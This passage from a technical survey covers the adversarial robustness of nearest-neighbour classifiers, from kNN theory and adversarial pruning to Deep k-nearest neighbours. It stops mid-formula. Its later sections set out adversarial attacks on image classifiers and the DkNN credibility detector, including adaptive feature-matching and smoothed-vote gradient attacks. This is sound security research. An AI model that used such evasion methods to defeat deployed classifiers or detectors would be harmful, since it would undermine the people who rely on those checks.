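where $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ sets the probability of failure, and $\Delta_n$ is a margin that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, the classifier then has robustness radius $r$ at every point that lies deep enough inside one class. "Deep enough" means that $\eta$ stays on the same side of ½, by more than $\Delta_n$, at every point within $r$ of $x$ and also throughout a small ball around each of those points, just large enough to hold slightly more than a fraction $k_n/n$ of the data. Under some continuity conditions,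 these regions expand to fill the whole region where the Bayes-optimal classifier is itself robust.

The number of neighbours has to grow this fast because robustness requires the vote to be representative at every point the attacker can reach, while accuracy requires this only at a typical input. A standard bound, which holds for all balls at once, limits the surplus of one label that can arise by chance to the order of $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ examples. In a region where the true class leads by a margin of $\Delta$, its expected lead among $k$ neighbours is of order $\Delta k$, so the vote is safe once $\Delta k$ exceeds that surplus.

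For a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is about 22,700. The margin is at most ½, so the formula gives at least 45,000 neighbours, even without its constant. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri accept that such values are impractical and leave open whether k has to grow so fast.

The Bayes-optimal classifier may also be the wrong target for robustness. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) describes inputs on a line where the more probable label alternates in stripes narrower than the attacker's budget. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the stripes, so an attacker can always change its answer, and its astuteness is zero. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, and no attack can change its answer, so its astuteness is one half.

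### Cleaning the data for a single neighbour

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri propose using one neighbour on a cleaned training set instead of a huge k. Their algorithm first takes a vote among the $3\log(2n/\delta)/\Delta^2$ nearest neighbours of each training example and accepts the result only if the average label is more than $\Delta$ away from ½. It then marks an example if its label matches its accepted vote and every training example within distance $r$ has the same accepted vote. Finally, it finds the largest set of training examples that includes all the marked ones and in which examples with different labels are more than $r$ apart. New inputs get the label of their nearest neighbour in that set.

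In the experiments, $\Delta$ is 0.45 and $\delta$ is 0.1. With 2,000 training examples, the formula gives about 157 neighbours, at least 95% of which must agree. The vote among these neighbours takes place once, during cleaning, and prediction uses only one neighbour.

The paper states that for inputs well inside a class, with a marked example within distance $\tau$, the robustness radius is at least $r-2\tau$, but its proof does not establish this. Kept examples with different labels may be only slightly more than $r$ apart, and the boundary between two such examples is halfway. Even an input that coincides with a kept example may therefore be only about $r/2$ from a wrong label. The triangle inequality gives a lower bound of $r/2-\tau$. Later work avoids the problem by requiring a gap of $2r$ between examples with different labels.

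Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri compared their cleaned classifier with standard 1-nearest-neighbour and with two versions of adversarial training, which for a nearest-neighbour classifier means storing adversarial copies of the training examples under their original labels. They used two interlocking half-moons in the plane (2,000 training examples), abalone shell measurements for predicting the animal's age (500 examples, seven measurements each), and handwritten 1s and 7s (2,000 images). In the white-box tests, the cleaned classifier was the most accurate at every budget on the half-moons and the abalone data. On the digits, it was slightly less accurate than the others at small budgets and more accurate at large ones.

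These tests probably overstate the robustness of all the classifiers, because neither white-box attack finds the smallest change that changes the prediction. One moves the input along a straight line determined by its nearest example from another class, and the other attacks a smooth substitute for the neighbours' vote. The cleaned rule's advantage was clearest where there were many examples relative to the number of dimensions, as the theory predicts.

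### Separated classes

Nearest-neighbour classifiers can be much more robust if the classes do not overlap. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are more than $2r$ apart, and an attacker moves an input $x$ by at most $r-\gamma$, for some small $\gamma$, to a new point $x'$. Every stored example of another class is more than $2r$ from $x$, so it is more than $r+\gamma$ from $x'$. If the training set has an example of the correct class within $2\gamma$ of $x$, that example is at most $r+\gamma$ from $x'$, so the nearest neighbour of $x'$ has the correct label.

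A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust if there is a gap between the classes and enough training data that every input has a close neighbour of its own class. This argument works in any norm. It does not contradict the theorem about fixed k, because when the classes are separated, nearby inputs always have the same label and $\eta$ is always 0 or 1.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove a version of this in the limit of infinite data. They call a learning method *r*-consistent if, as the training set grows, its astuteness at radius $r-\gamma$ approaches the best that any classifier can achieve at radius $r$, for every small $\gamma$. On separated data, kNN is *r*-consistent whenever $k/n$ goes to zero, including when k = 1.

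Other non-parametric methods can fail on the same data even when their accuracy converges to the optimum. A histogram classifier cuts the space into boxes and labels each by majority vote. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider one class spread evenly over the interval from 0 to ¼ and another from ½ to 1. The box from ¼ to ½ never contains training data, so it keeps a default label. If the default is the second class, an input at 0.24 is 0.01 from a region where it would be misclassified, and astuteness at radius 0.1 stays at 80% however much training data is added. A nearest-neighbour classifier instead places its boundary in the middle of the empty interval.

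Their general condition for a voting method is that distant examples lose all their weight in the vote, both at the input and at every point the attacker can reach. The classical theorem for accuracy requires this only at the input. On noise-free half-moons with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the measured astuteness of 1-nearest-neighbour rose to 1 as the training set grew, while that of the histogram classifier settled at 0.5.

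### Deleting examples to create a gap

Few real datasets have such a gap, so Yang and colleagues create one by adversarial pruning. They delete the fewest training examples needed to ensure that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart.

The calculation uses a graph in which each training example is a point, and a line joins two examples if they have different labels and are within $2r$ of each other. The task is to remove as few points as possible so that no lines remain, which is the minimum vertex cover problem. With two classes, every line joins one class to the other, so a standard matching algorithm finds the exact solution in time proportional to the number of lines times $\sqrt n$. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary. Removing more points than necessary discards usable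 data but still leaves the full $2r$ gap between classes.

For example, let $r=0.5$ and suppose class A has examples at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, while class B has examples at 0.6, 3 and 3.5. The B at 0.6 is within $2r=1$ of all three As, and no other pair of opposite labels is that close. Deleting this B removes all three conflicts, whereas keeping it would require deleting all three As. Before pruning, a class-A input at 0.5 is misclassified after moving 0.05. After pruning, it has to move 1.5, to the midpoint between 1 and 3. Pruning thus tends to delete the isolated examples with noisy labels that make a one-nearest-neighbour classifier fragile.

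Yang and colleagues used their exact attack to measure the effect on 1-nearest-neighbour, with features scaled between 0 and 1 and $r=0.3$. The table gives the mean ℓ∞ distance to a wrong label over 100 correctly classified inputs, and the accuracy on 200 unaltered inputs.

| Dataset | Mean distance, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Training examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.137 → 0.193 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 98% |
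| Australian | 0.151 → 0.249 | 80.5% → 82.0% | 93% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.070 → 0.097 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 86% |
| Covtype | 0.066 → 0.289 | 72.5% → 68.5% | 71% |
| Fourclass | 0.090 → 0.278 | 100% → 75.0% | 68% |
| Diabetes | 0.035 → 0.164 | 69.5% → 66.0% | 67% |
| Half-moons | 0.058 → 0.161 | 92.0% → 84.0% | 57% |

Across all nine datasets, the distance grew by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7. The largest gain, on Diabetes, means little because the robust version at $r=0.3$ scored 66.0%, the same as a more heavily pruned classifier that gave every input the same label. Accuracy on Fourclass fell by a quarter. The gains on Cancer and Australian were smaller but came with no loss of accuracy.

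The results depend heavily on $r$. On the half-moons, $r=0.1$ gave nearly the same distance as $r=0.3$ (0.151) and an accuracy of 91.5%. At $r=0.5$, accuracy on the half-moons fell to 48%, and in one clothing task pruning removed half of the training images and left the classifier with 49.5% accuracy. The classes in such data are not separated by a gap that wide, so pruning can most reliably keep opposite labels apart by deleting one class.

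A gap of 0.6 between stored digits does not guarantee that test digits can withstand a change of 0.3. Yang and colleagues prune and attack under the ℓ∞ norm, but these classifiers measure Euclidean distance, and shifting each of a digit's 25 features by 0.06 already moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.3. Test digits also start some distance from the nearest stored example, which uses up part of the gap.

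The older cleaning rule of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri did as well as pruning on four of the nine datasets and worse on the other five. Adversarial training made 1-nearest-neighbour less robust on eight of the nine, probably because an adversarial copy lies close to the other class, so storing it under its original label brings the two classes closer together.

When classes overlap, there may be no perfectly astute classifier, so the target is the best achievable astuteness at radius $r$. Yang and colleagues had shown that a classifier reaches this target by choosing one region per class, at least $2r$ apart, that together contain as many correctly labelled inputs as possible. Adversarial pruning solves the same problem on the training sample. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that pruning followed by kNN is $r$-consistent for every two-class distribution and every $r>0$, as long as $k/n$ goes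 to zero. Even $k=1$ is enough, because pruning has already removed the noise that makes it fail on unpruned data.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had considered keeping the largest separated subset but rejected it because they considered the subset unstable even for large $n$. This is compatible with the later theorem because several quite different subsets can be almost equally large, and the theorem concerns the astuteness of the resulting classifier, whichever subset pruning selects. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples a given dataset needs.

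### How the need for data grows with dimension

The argument for separated classes requires an example of the correct class close to every possible input. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) work out what this requires when the data occupy only a small part of the space. They assume that each class lies on its own manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. For example, images of one object turning on a table would trace out a curve, however many pixels they contain.

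Let the reach be the shortest distance from the data to the points that are equally close to two classes, which makes it half the gap between the classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that 1-nearest-neighbour is correct at every point within $\varepsilon$ of the data if each point of a manifold has a training example of its class within

$$\delta\le 2(\text{reach}-\varepsilon).$$

This is the condition derived above, with $r$ as the reach and $r-\gamma$ as $\varepsilon$.

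The number of examples needed to satisfy the condition grows exponentially with the dimension $m$ of the manifold and does not depend on the number of pixels. Covering a cube with sides of length 1 to within 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm takes $5^m$ points, which is 25 for $m=2$, about 9.8 million for $m=10$ and about 95 trillion for $m=20$.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to compare nearest neighbours with adversarial training, which they model as a method that guarantees correct labels only inside balls around the training examples, with a radius equal to the reach. Such balls cover the surroundings of the manifold only if the examples are twice as dense, with $\delta\le\text{reach}-\varepsilon$. For two parallel flat sheets, they prove that the ball-based method needs at least order $2^{m/2}$ times as many training examples. Voronoi cells do better because, when the examples are dense, they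 stretch far out in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, where an attacker has most of its options. The theorem compares only guarantees, so it does not cover the labels a trained network assigns outside the balls, which are often correct.

The relevant dimension is the intrinsic dimension, which *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes as the minimum number of variables needed to represent the data. Local intrinsic dimension applies to a single point and depends on the distribution of its distances to the other points. Roughly, if the number of examples within distance $s$ of a point grows like $s^\ell$, the point's local intrinsic dimension is $\ell$.

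Amsaleg and colleagues argued in 2017 that vulnerability increases with the intrinsic dimension $\ell$. They gave a method for attacking nearest-neighbour classifiers and showed that it becomes more effective as $\ell$ rises. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) restates a later theorem by the same group about the change needed to move an example to a different place in the ranking of neighbours. As $\ell$ grows, the expected size of this change shrinks relative to the distances involved, and the actual size varies less around the expected value.

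This happens because, under the growth law, the distance to the $j$-th nearest example is roughly proportional to $j^{1/\ell}$. For $\ell=2$, the thousandth neighbour is about 32 times as far away as the first, but for $\ell=20$ it is only 1.4 times as far, so a small relative change in the distances can make it closer than the first. The theorem concerns relative changes, so the absolute change may still be large if all the distances are large.

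Real images may not meet these assumptions. Some labels are wrong or debatable, which brings back the problem with a fixed k. The images of a class may not form a smooth manifold, and the gap between classes may be tiny in the norm that limits the attacker. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri think it is implausible that classes in real data lie very close together. If they are right, the problem is mainly too few training examples. With a large enough gap and dense enough data, a single neighbour would classify every unaltered image correctly, but kNN on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 is right about a third of the time.

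### The best possible rates under attack

The consistency theorems describe the limit as the amount of data grows without bound. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) calculate the fastest rate at which any method can approach that limit when the two classes blend into each other and $\eta$ crosses ½.

They compare a classifier $f$ under attack with the Bayes-optimal classifier without one. The adversarial excess risk $\mathcal E_r(f)$ is the error rate of $f$ against an attacker with budget $r$, minus the ordinary error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier. The ordinary excess risk $\mathcal E_0(f)$ is the same quantity without an attack. The boundary mass $B_r(f)$ is the probability that a random input has points with both labels within distance $r$. For every classifier and every distribution,

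$$\tfrac12 S\ \le\ \mathcal E_r(f)\ \le\ S,\qquad\text{where } S=B_r(f)+\mathcal E_0(f).$$

The upper bound holds because $f$ can err under attack only if it was already wrong or if the attacker can reach both labels. For the lower bound, the attacker always succeeds at an input near the boundary of $f$, while the Bayes-optimal classifier errs there with probability $\tfrac12-|\eta-\tfrac12|$, so the excess is $\tfrac12+|\eta-\tfrac12|$. The ordinary excess at that input is at most $2|\eta-\tfrac12|$, so adding 1 for the boundary mass and halving gives at most $\tfrac12+|\eta-\tfrac12|$. Away from the boundary, the attack cannot change the prediction. A robust classifier therefore needs to be accurate and have a boundary that passes close to few inputs.

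The best achievable rate depends on two properties of the data. The smoothness $\beta$ measures how gradually $\eta$ changes, and the margin exponent $\alpha$ measures how rarely it is near ½, in that the probability of $|\eta-\tfrac12|\le t$ is at most of order $t^\alpha$. If $\eta$ is equally smooth in all directions and $\alpha\beta<1$, the smallest worst-case excess risk is of order

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

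For larger $\alpha\beta$, the second term becomes proportional to $r$, with an extra logarithmic factor in one borderline case. More data reduces only the first term, because the second remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

To reach this rate, Zhang and colleagues fit a polynomial to the labels within each cell of a grid and predict class 1 where the polynomial is at least ½. The cells need a width of order

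$$n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}\quad\text{or}\quad r^{1/(\beta+1)},\ \text{whichever is larger.}$$

The first width is the usual one for accuracy. The second depends on which small features of the boundary are worth keeping. Suppose that along a line $\eta$ dips below ½ over a stretch of length $h$. The dip has a depth of about $h^\beta$, so a classifier that smooths over it adds about $h\cdot h^\beta=h^{\beta+1}$ to its ordinary risk. A classifier that keeps the dip has extra boundary there, which adds about $r$ to the boundary mass. The two increases are equal at $h=r^{1/(\beta+1)}$, so it is better to smooth away narrower dips.

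With $\beta=1$, two dimensions, a million examples and a budget of 0.01, the width should be about 0.03 for accuracy alone and 0.1 for robustness, ignoring constants. A square window of width $h$ contains about $nh^2$ examples, so the corresponding k rises from roughly 1,000 to 10,000. This conversion to k is heuristic, because the theorem is about local polynomials on a grid and does not show that kNN achieves the same rate.

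The case for a single neighbour requires a gap between the classes. Zhang and colleagues' setting has no gap, because inputs have positive density everywhere in the unit cube, including along the boundary, so the larger k does not conflict with that case. Images, however, fill almost none of their pixel space. For 784 pixels and 60,000 examples with $\beta=1$, the formula gives a width of 0.99, nearly the full range from black to white, so these rates are informative only for data with few dimensions.

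## Deep k-nearest neighbours: comparing an input with training data at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) avoids the problems of pixel distance by running the neighbour vote on learned features. It leaves the weights of an ordinary trained network unchanged and replaces only the last step, which turns the network's final scores into a label.

### The argument for checking every layer

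Papernot and McDaniel treat the image as the network's first representation, which is in the correct class by definition. When an adversarial image fools the network, the final representation is in the wrong class, so some layer in between must have moved it from one class to the other. An ordinary network predicts from its last layer alone, while DkNN also looks at the image's neighbours in earlier layers. If an altered picture of a panda has pandas as neighbours in the lower layers and school buses in the upper ones, the disagreement suggests that the final label is wrong.

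Checking every layer should also leave an attacker less freedom. To fool an ordinary network, the attacker only has to raise one wrong score above the right one, and the layers can magnify a tiny change in the pixels enough to do this. An altered image fools DkNN without causing any disagreement only if its nearest neighbours at every layer, including the first, are training examples of the wrong class. The first layer responds to simple patterns such as edges, and no earlier layer has magnified the change. Papernot and McDaniel therefore expect it to be hard to match the wrong class there without changing what the image shows.

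Adversarial training aims to label every altered image correctly, whereas DkNN is meant to give a low score to any prediction that the training data do not support. DkNN can mislabel an adversarial input and still achieve this aim, provided the score is low enough to reveal the error.

Some layer must move the image to the wrong class, but DkNN may be unable to detect the move. It checks the outputs of layers, starting with the first, but not the pixels, so if the first layer makes the whole move, every layer it checks gives the same wrong class. DkNN also needs neighbours in the early layers to have the right labels, which is doubtful for photographs like those in CIFAR-10, because their classes are still mixed together in a shallow layer. Finally, each layer computes its output from the layer before, so agreement between four layers is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate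 classifiers.

### From neighbours to a label

Papernot and McDaniel's network for MNIST has three convolutional layers and a final layer that outputs the ten class scores. For one 28 by 28 image, these layers output 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10 numbers. DkNN stores all four outputs for every training image. For 60,000 images, the first layer alone requires storing about 750 million numbers.

Comparing a new input with all of these would be slow, so DkNN uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that vectors pointing in similar directions tend to share a bucket. DkNN compares the input only with the training examples that share a bucket with it and keeps the k with the highest cosine similarity. The search is approximate because a true neighbour can land in a different bucket.

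Let $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ be the list of labels of the k neighbours at layer $\lambda$. For each candidate label $j$, DkNN counts the neighbours, over all $l$ layers, that have some other label:

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda(x): i\neq j\}\right|.$$

Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity of the input with label $j$. The count means little without a comparison, because a dozen disagreeing neighbours might be normal for blurry photographs and very unusual for clean digits. DkNN therefore uses a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. (A training example would be no use here, because it would find itself among its own neighbours.) For each calibration example, DkNN computes the nonconformity with the true label. If $A$ is the collection of these scores, the p-value of candidate label $j$ is the share of them that are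 at least as large as the new input's score:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{a\in A: a\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

For example, take four layers with k = 75, which gives 300 neighbours, and suppose the new input is a handwritten 6 with these neighbours:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled 6 | Neighbours labelled 5 |
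|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 3 |
| 3 | 75 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Total | 288 | 12 |

Twelve neighbours disagree with the candidate label 6. If 75 of the 750 calibration examples score 12 or more, the p-value is 75/750 = 0.10. For the label 5, 288 neighbours disagree, and for every other digit all 300 do. If no calibration example scores 288 or more, these labels all have a p-value of zero. DkNN then predicts a 6 with a confidence of 1 and a credibility of 0.10.

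The credibility is low even though 96% of the neighbours agree, because nine in ten calibration examples had fewer disagreeing neighbours. In a DkNN for MNIST that Sitawarin and Wagner tested in 2020, agreement of about 98% likewise corresponded to a credibility of only 0.275. An input whose neighbours all agree always gets a credibility of 1, whichever class they agree on.

The p-value falls as the number of disagreeing neighbours rises, so apart from ties DkNN predicts the most common label among all 300 neighbours. The calibration set affects the scores but not the label. The count also doesn't depend on which layers the disagreeing neighbours come from. Twelve disagreeing neighbours give the same credibility whether they are all in the first layer or all in the last, although the argument for DkNN is about a change of class between lower and higher layers.

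### What credibility measures

This use of a calibration set is a form of conformal prediction, a general method for attaching p-values to a classifier's predictions. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, the method guarantees that the p-value of the true label falls below 0.10 for at most about 10% of them. Credibility is the largest p-value of any label, so at most about 10% of legitimate inputs can have a credibility below 0.10. The guarantee limits only false alarms. An attacker's inputs do not come from the calibration source, and the theory does not limit how many of them can have high credibility.

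A credibility of 0.10 also does not mean that the prediction has a 10% chance of being right. Papernot and McDaniel plot accuracy against credibility and treat a diagonal line as the ideal, but this is the wrong standard for a p-value. If accuracy equalled credibility at every level, the average credibility on a test set would equal the overall accuracy. When Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST in 2019, its average credibility on unaltered images was 0.66, although it labelled almost 99% of them correctly. Many low-credibility predictions on unaltered images are therefore correct.

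Credibility is low on images unlike the training data. Papernot and McDaniel tested their MNIST model on pictures of the letters A to J and on digits rotated by 45 degrees. Credibility averaged 6% on the letters and 9% on the rotated digits, while the network's top probability averaged 33% and 31%. For the SVHN model, trained on photographs of house numbers, credibility averaged 15% on CIFAR-10 images and 18% on rotated house numbers, while the network's top probability averaged 52% and 33%. The two scores have different scales, since the network's probability is above 0.8 on nearly all ordinary test images while credibility is more spread out. Even so, if credibility averages about 66% on ordinary digits, it falls to about a tenth of its usual value on the letters, while the network's probability falls only to about a third.

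The higher figures on SVHN are probably due to the calibration set as well as the images. When DkNN mislabels a calibration example, some wrong label has at least as many votes as the true one, so at least 150 of the 300 neighbours disagree with the true label. DkNN mislabels about 9% of SVHN images, which would be about 68 of the 750 calibration examples. Any prediction with at least half the votes therefore has a credibility of at least 0.09, however unusual the input. On MNIST, where DkNN mislabels about 1% of images, this minimum is about 0.01.

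High credibility can also help identify questionable labels. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images on which DkNN confidently predicted a different label from the official one. In the examples they show, the official label is either plainly wrong, such as a 4 labelled as a 9, or open to dispute.

Recent work mostly uses DkNN for this kind of score. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) lists it among methods that detect adversarial inputs without training on attack examples. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) uses credibility to flag outlying inputs to a network that selects radio beams. *DANCE* (2026) includes a one-layer version with 75 neighbours as a baseline for conformal prediction.

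### The 2018 experiments

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They chose k = 75 by searching over parameter values and held out 750 test images for calibration on MNIST and SVHN, and 850 on GTSRB. The GTSRB network had five layers instead of four. On unaltered images, DkNN was about as accurate as the network alone. It scored 99.1% against the network's 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN, and 93.6% against 93.4% on GTSRB.

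They then attacked the network in three ways and gave the resulting images to both classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel up or down by the full ℓ∞ budget, according to the gradient's sign. The basic iterative method (BIM) is a version of projected gradient descent, and on MNIST it took 100 steps of 0.01. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that works. It minimises

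$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\left(Z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq y}Z_j(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\right),$$

where $Z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ before it converts the scores to probabilities, $y$ is the true class, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The margin $\kappa$ is the lead over the true class beyond which the attack gains nothing by pushing further.

The table shows the accuracy of the two classifiers on the same altered images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

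| Dataset | Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | none | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | none | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | none | 3.0% | 74.5% |

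DkNN did better than the network in every row. Papernot and McDaniel attribute this to the early layers, where the neighbours of an altered image often still have its original label and can outvote those from the later layers. They also counted how many different labels appear among the 75 neighbours at each layer. The number falls from the first layer to the last for all images, but in the lower layers it is higher for adversarial images than for unaltered ones, which is the kind of inconsistency their argument predicts.

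DkNN still mislabelled most of the FGSM and BIM images, except the FGSM images on MNIST. However, its credibility was below 0.5 on most adversarial images, and when credibility was high, the label was often correct. The network, by contrast, gave most of the FGSM and BIM images a wrong label, often with a probability above 0.9. *AdvKnn* (2019) presents an attack that targets DkNN itself and states that credibility does not detect it.

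### Why the Carlini-Wagner figures say little

The most impressive results in the table, those for the Carlini-Wagner attack, are the least informative because Papernot and McDaniel ran the attack with $\kappa=0$. With this setting, the attack's objective doesn't reward changing an image further once a wrong class scores as high as the true one. The attack also minimises the size of the change, so its images end up barely past the network's own boundary.

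DkNN's boundary differs from the plain network's because three quarters of its votes on MNIST come from layers before the last. An image that has just crossed one classifier's boundary will often still be on the correct side of another's, even if the second classifier is only slightly harder to fool, or no harder on average. The figure of 94.4% therefore shows that the two boundaries differ, but it does not measure how far an image must move to cross DkNN's. When Sitawarin and Wagner later attacked the neighbour vote on MNIST, the attack needed a mean ℓ2 change of 1.75, only about a quarter more than the 1.40 that a Carlini-Wagner attack needed for the plain network.

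The BIM results support this reading. BIM does not target the neighbour vote either, but it keeps increasing the loss after the network's label has changed, so its images end up deeper in the wrong class. DkNN's accuracy is 13.6% to 17.9% on these images, compared with 74.5% to 94.4% on the Carlini-Wagner images. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM images have some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why other networks tend to misclassify them.

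### Matching the first layer of a guide image

Papernot and McDaniel recognised that these attacks ignored the defence, so they also tried an adaptive attack. It builds on a method from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) that alters one image so that its features at a chosen layer come close to those of a second image, called the guide.

Sabour and colleagues worked mostly with ImageNet photographs and allowed each colour value to change by at most 10 out of 255. When they matched the guide's features at the layer just before the class scores, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs. In another test, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours at that layer in 71% of pairs. This attack, which predates DkNN by two years, would very likely have defeated a neighbour vote that used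 only late features.

Early layers were much harder to match. At the same budget, the attack cut the distance between the altered image's features and the guide's to 12% of its original value at the late layer, but only to 66% at the second convolutional layer. A budget of 25 reduced these figures to 5% and 45%. Networks with random weights showed a similar pattern, so the pattern may come more from the architecture than from what the network has learned. These results are probably the best independent support for the idea that early layers restrict an attacker.

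Papernot and McDaniel therefore aimed at the first layer. They assumed an attacker who knows the training set, and for each image $x$ they chose as the guide $g$ the image from another class with the closest first-layer features. The attack then solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|f_1(x+\delta)-f_1(g)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $f_1$ gives the output of the first layer. The later layers see the image only through this output. If the match were exact, every later layer would give the same features for the altered image as for the guide, and DkNN would find the same neighbours for both.

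This reasoning is less secure when the match is only approximate. The later layers can magnify the remaining difference, just as they magnify an ordinary adversarial change, and the attack does nothing to control the result. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that the attack is also stricter than necessary, because the altered image only needs enough neighbours of the wrong class and does not have to resemble any particular guide. With 300 votes in total, an attacker could lose all 75 in the first layer and still win by 225 to 75, though the disagreeing neighbours would probably lower the credibility.

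The adaptive attack changed DkNN's label on 19.6% of MNIST images at $\epsilon=0.3$ and on 70.0% of SVHN images at $\epsilon=0.1$. BIM, which does not take DkNN into account, did better with smaller perturbations. DkNN mislabelled 83.2% of BIM's MNIST images at $\epsilon=0.25$ and 82.1% of its SVHN images at $\epsilon=0.05$. The adaptive attack's success rates are therefore poor estimates of what an attacker can achieve. The low rate on MNIST must come largely from the attack's objective, so it is not good evidence that DkNN is robust.

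### Did the successful images change class?

Papernot and McDaniel reply that the successful attacks were not true failures of the defence. They show a grid of altered images for each dataset, in test-set order, and judge that every image is either ambiguous to a person or now shows the digit that DkNN predicted. On this view, DkNN was right to change its answer, and the problem is that the ℓ∞ budget allows changes to an image's meaning.

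The authors are right that a classifier should not keep calling an image a 3 if the budget is large enough to turn it into an 8. However, their evidence that the budget is this large is their own reading of the images they display, and they do not report how often independent viewers would see a different digit. If the budget is too large, it is too large for every defence, which would be a reason to test all of them with smaller changes.

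For MNIST, the size of the allowed change counts against the strongest version of the reply. A change of at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white, so the original strokes stay more than twice as bright as anything the attack draws on the background. Setting every pixel above 0.5 to white and the rest to black would therefore recover most of the original digit, though the altered image may well look ambiguous at a glance. The reply is more plausible for SVHN. A house number in a dim photograph may differ from its background by less than 0.2, in which case shifting each by 0.1 towards the other is enough to erase a stroke.

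The choice of attack probably explains much of the change in meaning. The first layer turns the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into 12,544 numbers, each of which depends on an eight-by-eight patch of pixels. These numbers probably preserve most of the picture, so an attack that matches them to a guide image's numbers also pulls the picture towards the guide. Papernot and McDaniel also picked guides that were already similar to the image, which makes it easier for a small change to turn one into the other. Their images show that this attack tends to alter meaning when it succeeds, but not that every successful attack on DkNN must.

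Small images of digits may also be a special case. Sabour and colleagues found that their method did not always work on handwritten characters and low-resolution images, and that they sometimes had to allow perturbations large enough to make traces of the guide visible. On ordinary photographs, they found no case in which a viewer could make out the guide, although the match at early layers was only partial. The 2018 experiments do not show how well DkNN's early layers would resist attack on photographs, since all three datasets consist of small images of digits or signs.

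Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) attacked the neighbour vote on MNIST and reduced DkNN's accuracy to 17.44% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. They report that the attack's changes usually spread over the whole image without noticeably altering the digit.

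## Gradient attacks on the neighbour vote

The neighbour vote gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore wrote a smooth function that falls as an image gets closer to a wrong vote, and ran gradient descent on that function. For a single neighbour the idea already existed. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) replaced the nearest example with a weighted average over all the stored ones:

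$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x_i-x\|^2}\,Y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x_i-x\|^2}},$$

where $Y_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of example $i$'s class and zeros elsewhere. The nearest example gets the largest weight, and an ordinary gradient attack can differentiate the result. This is a poor imitation of DkNN, because the closest few examples dominate the average, whereas DkNN gives each of its 75 neighbours at every layer one equal vote.

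### A smooth count of neighbours

The 2019 attack uses guide samples, which are training examples of a wrong class that lie near the image. Minimising the sum of the squared distances to all the guides would waste effort, because the k nearest examples have equal votes and the rest have none. The slides for Sitawarin and Wagner's talk on *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) illustrate this with k = 3 and five guides. Getting close to two of the five is enough to win the vote, but it is hard to know in advance which two.

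An example votes only if its distance from the image is at most $\eta$, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Sitawarin and Wagner replace this yes-or-no condition with a sigmoid, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-\alpha t})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $t$ passes zero. For a network with $l$ layers and $m$ guides, the attack solves

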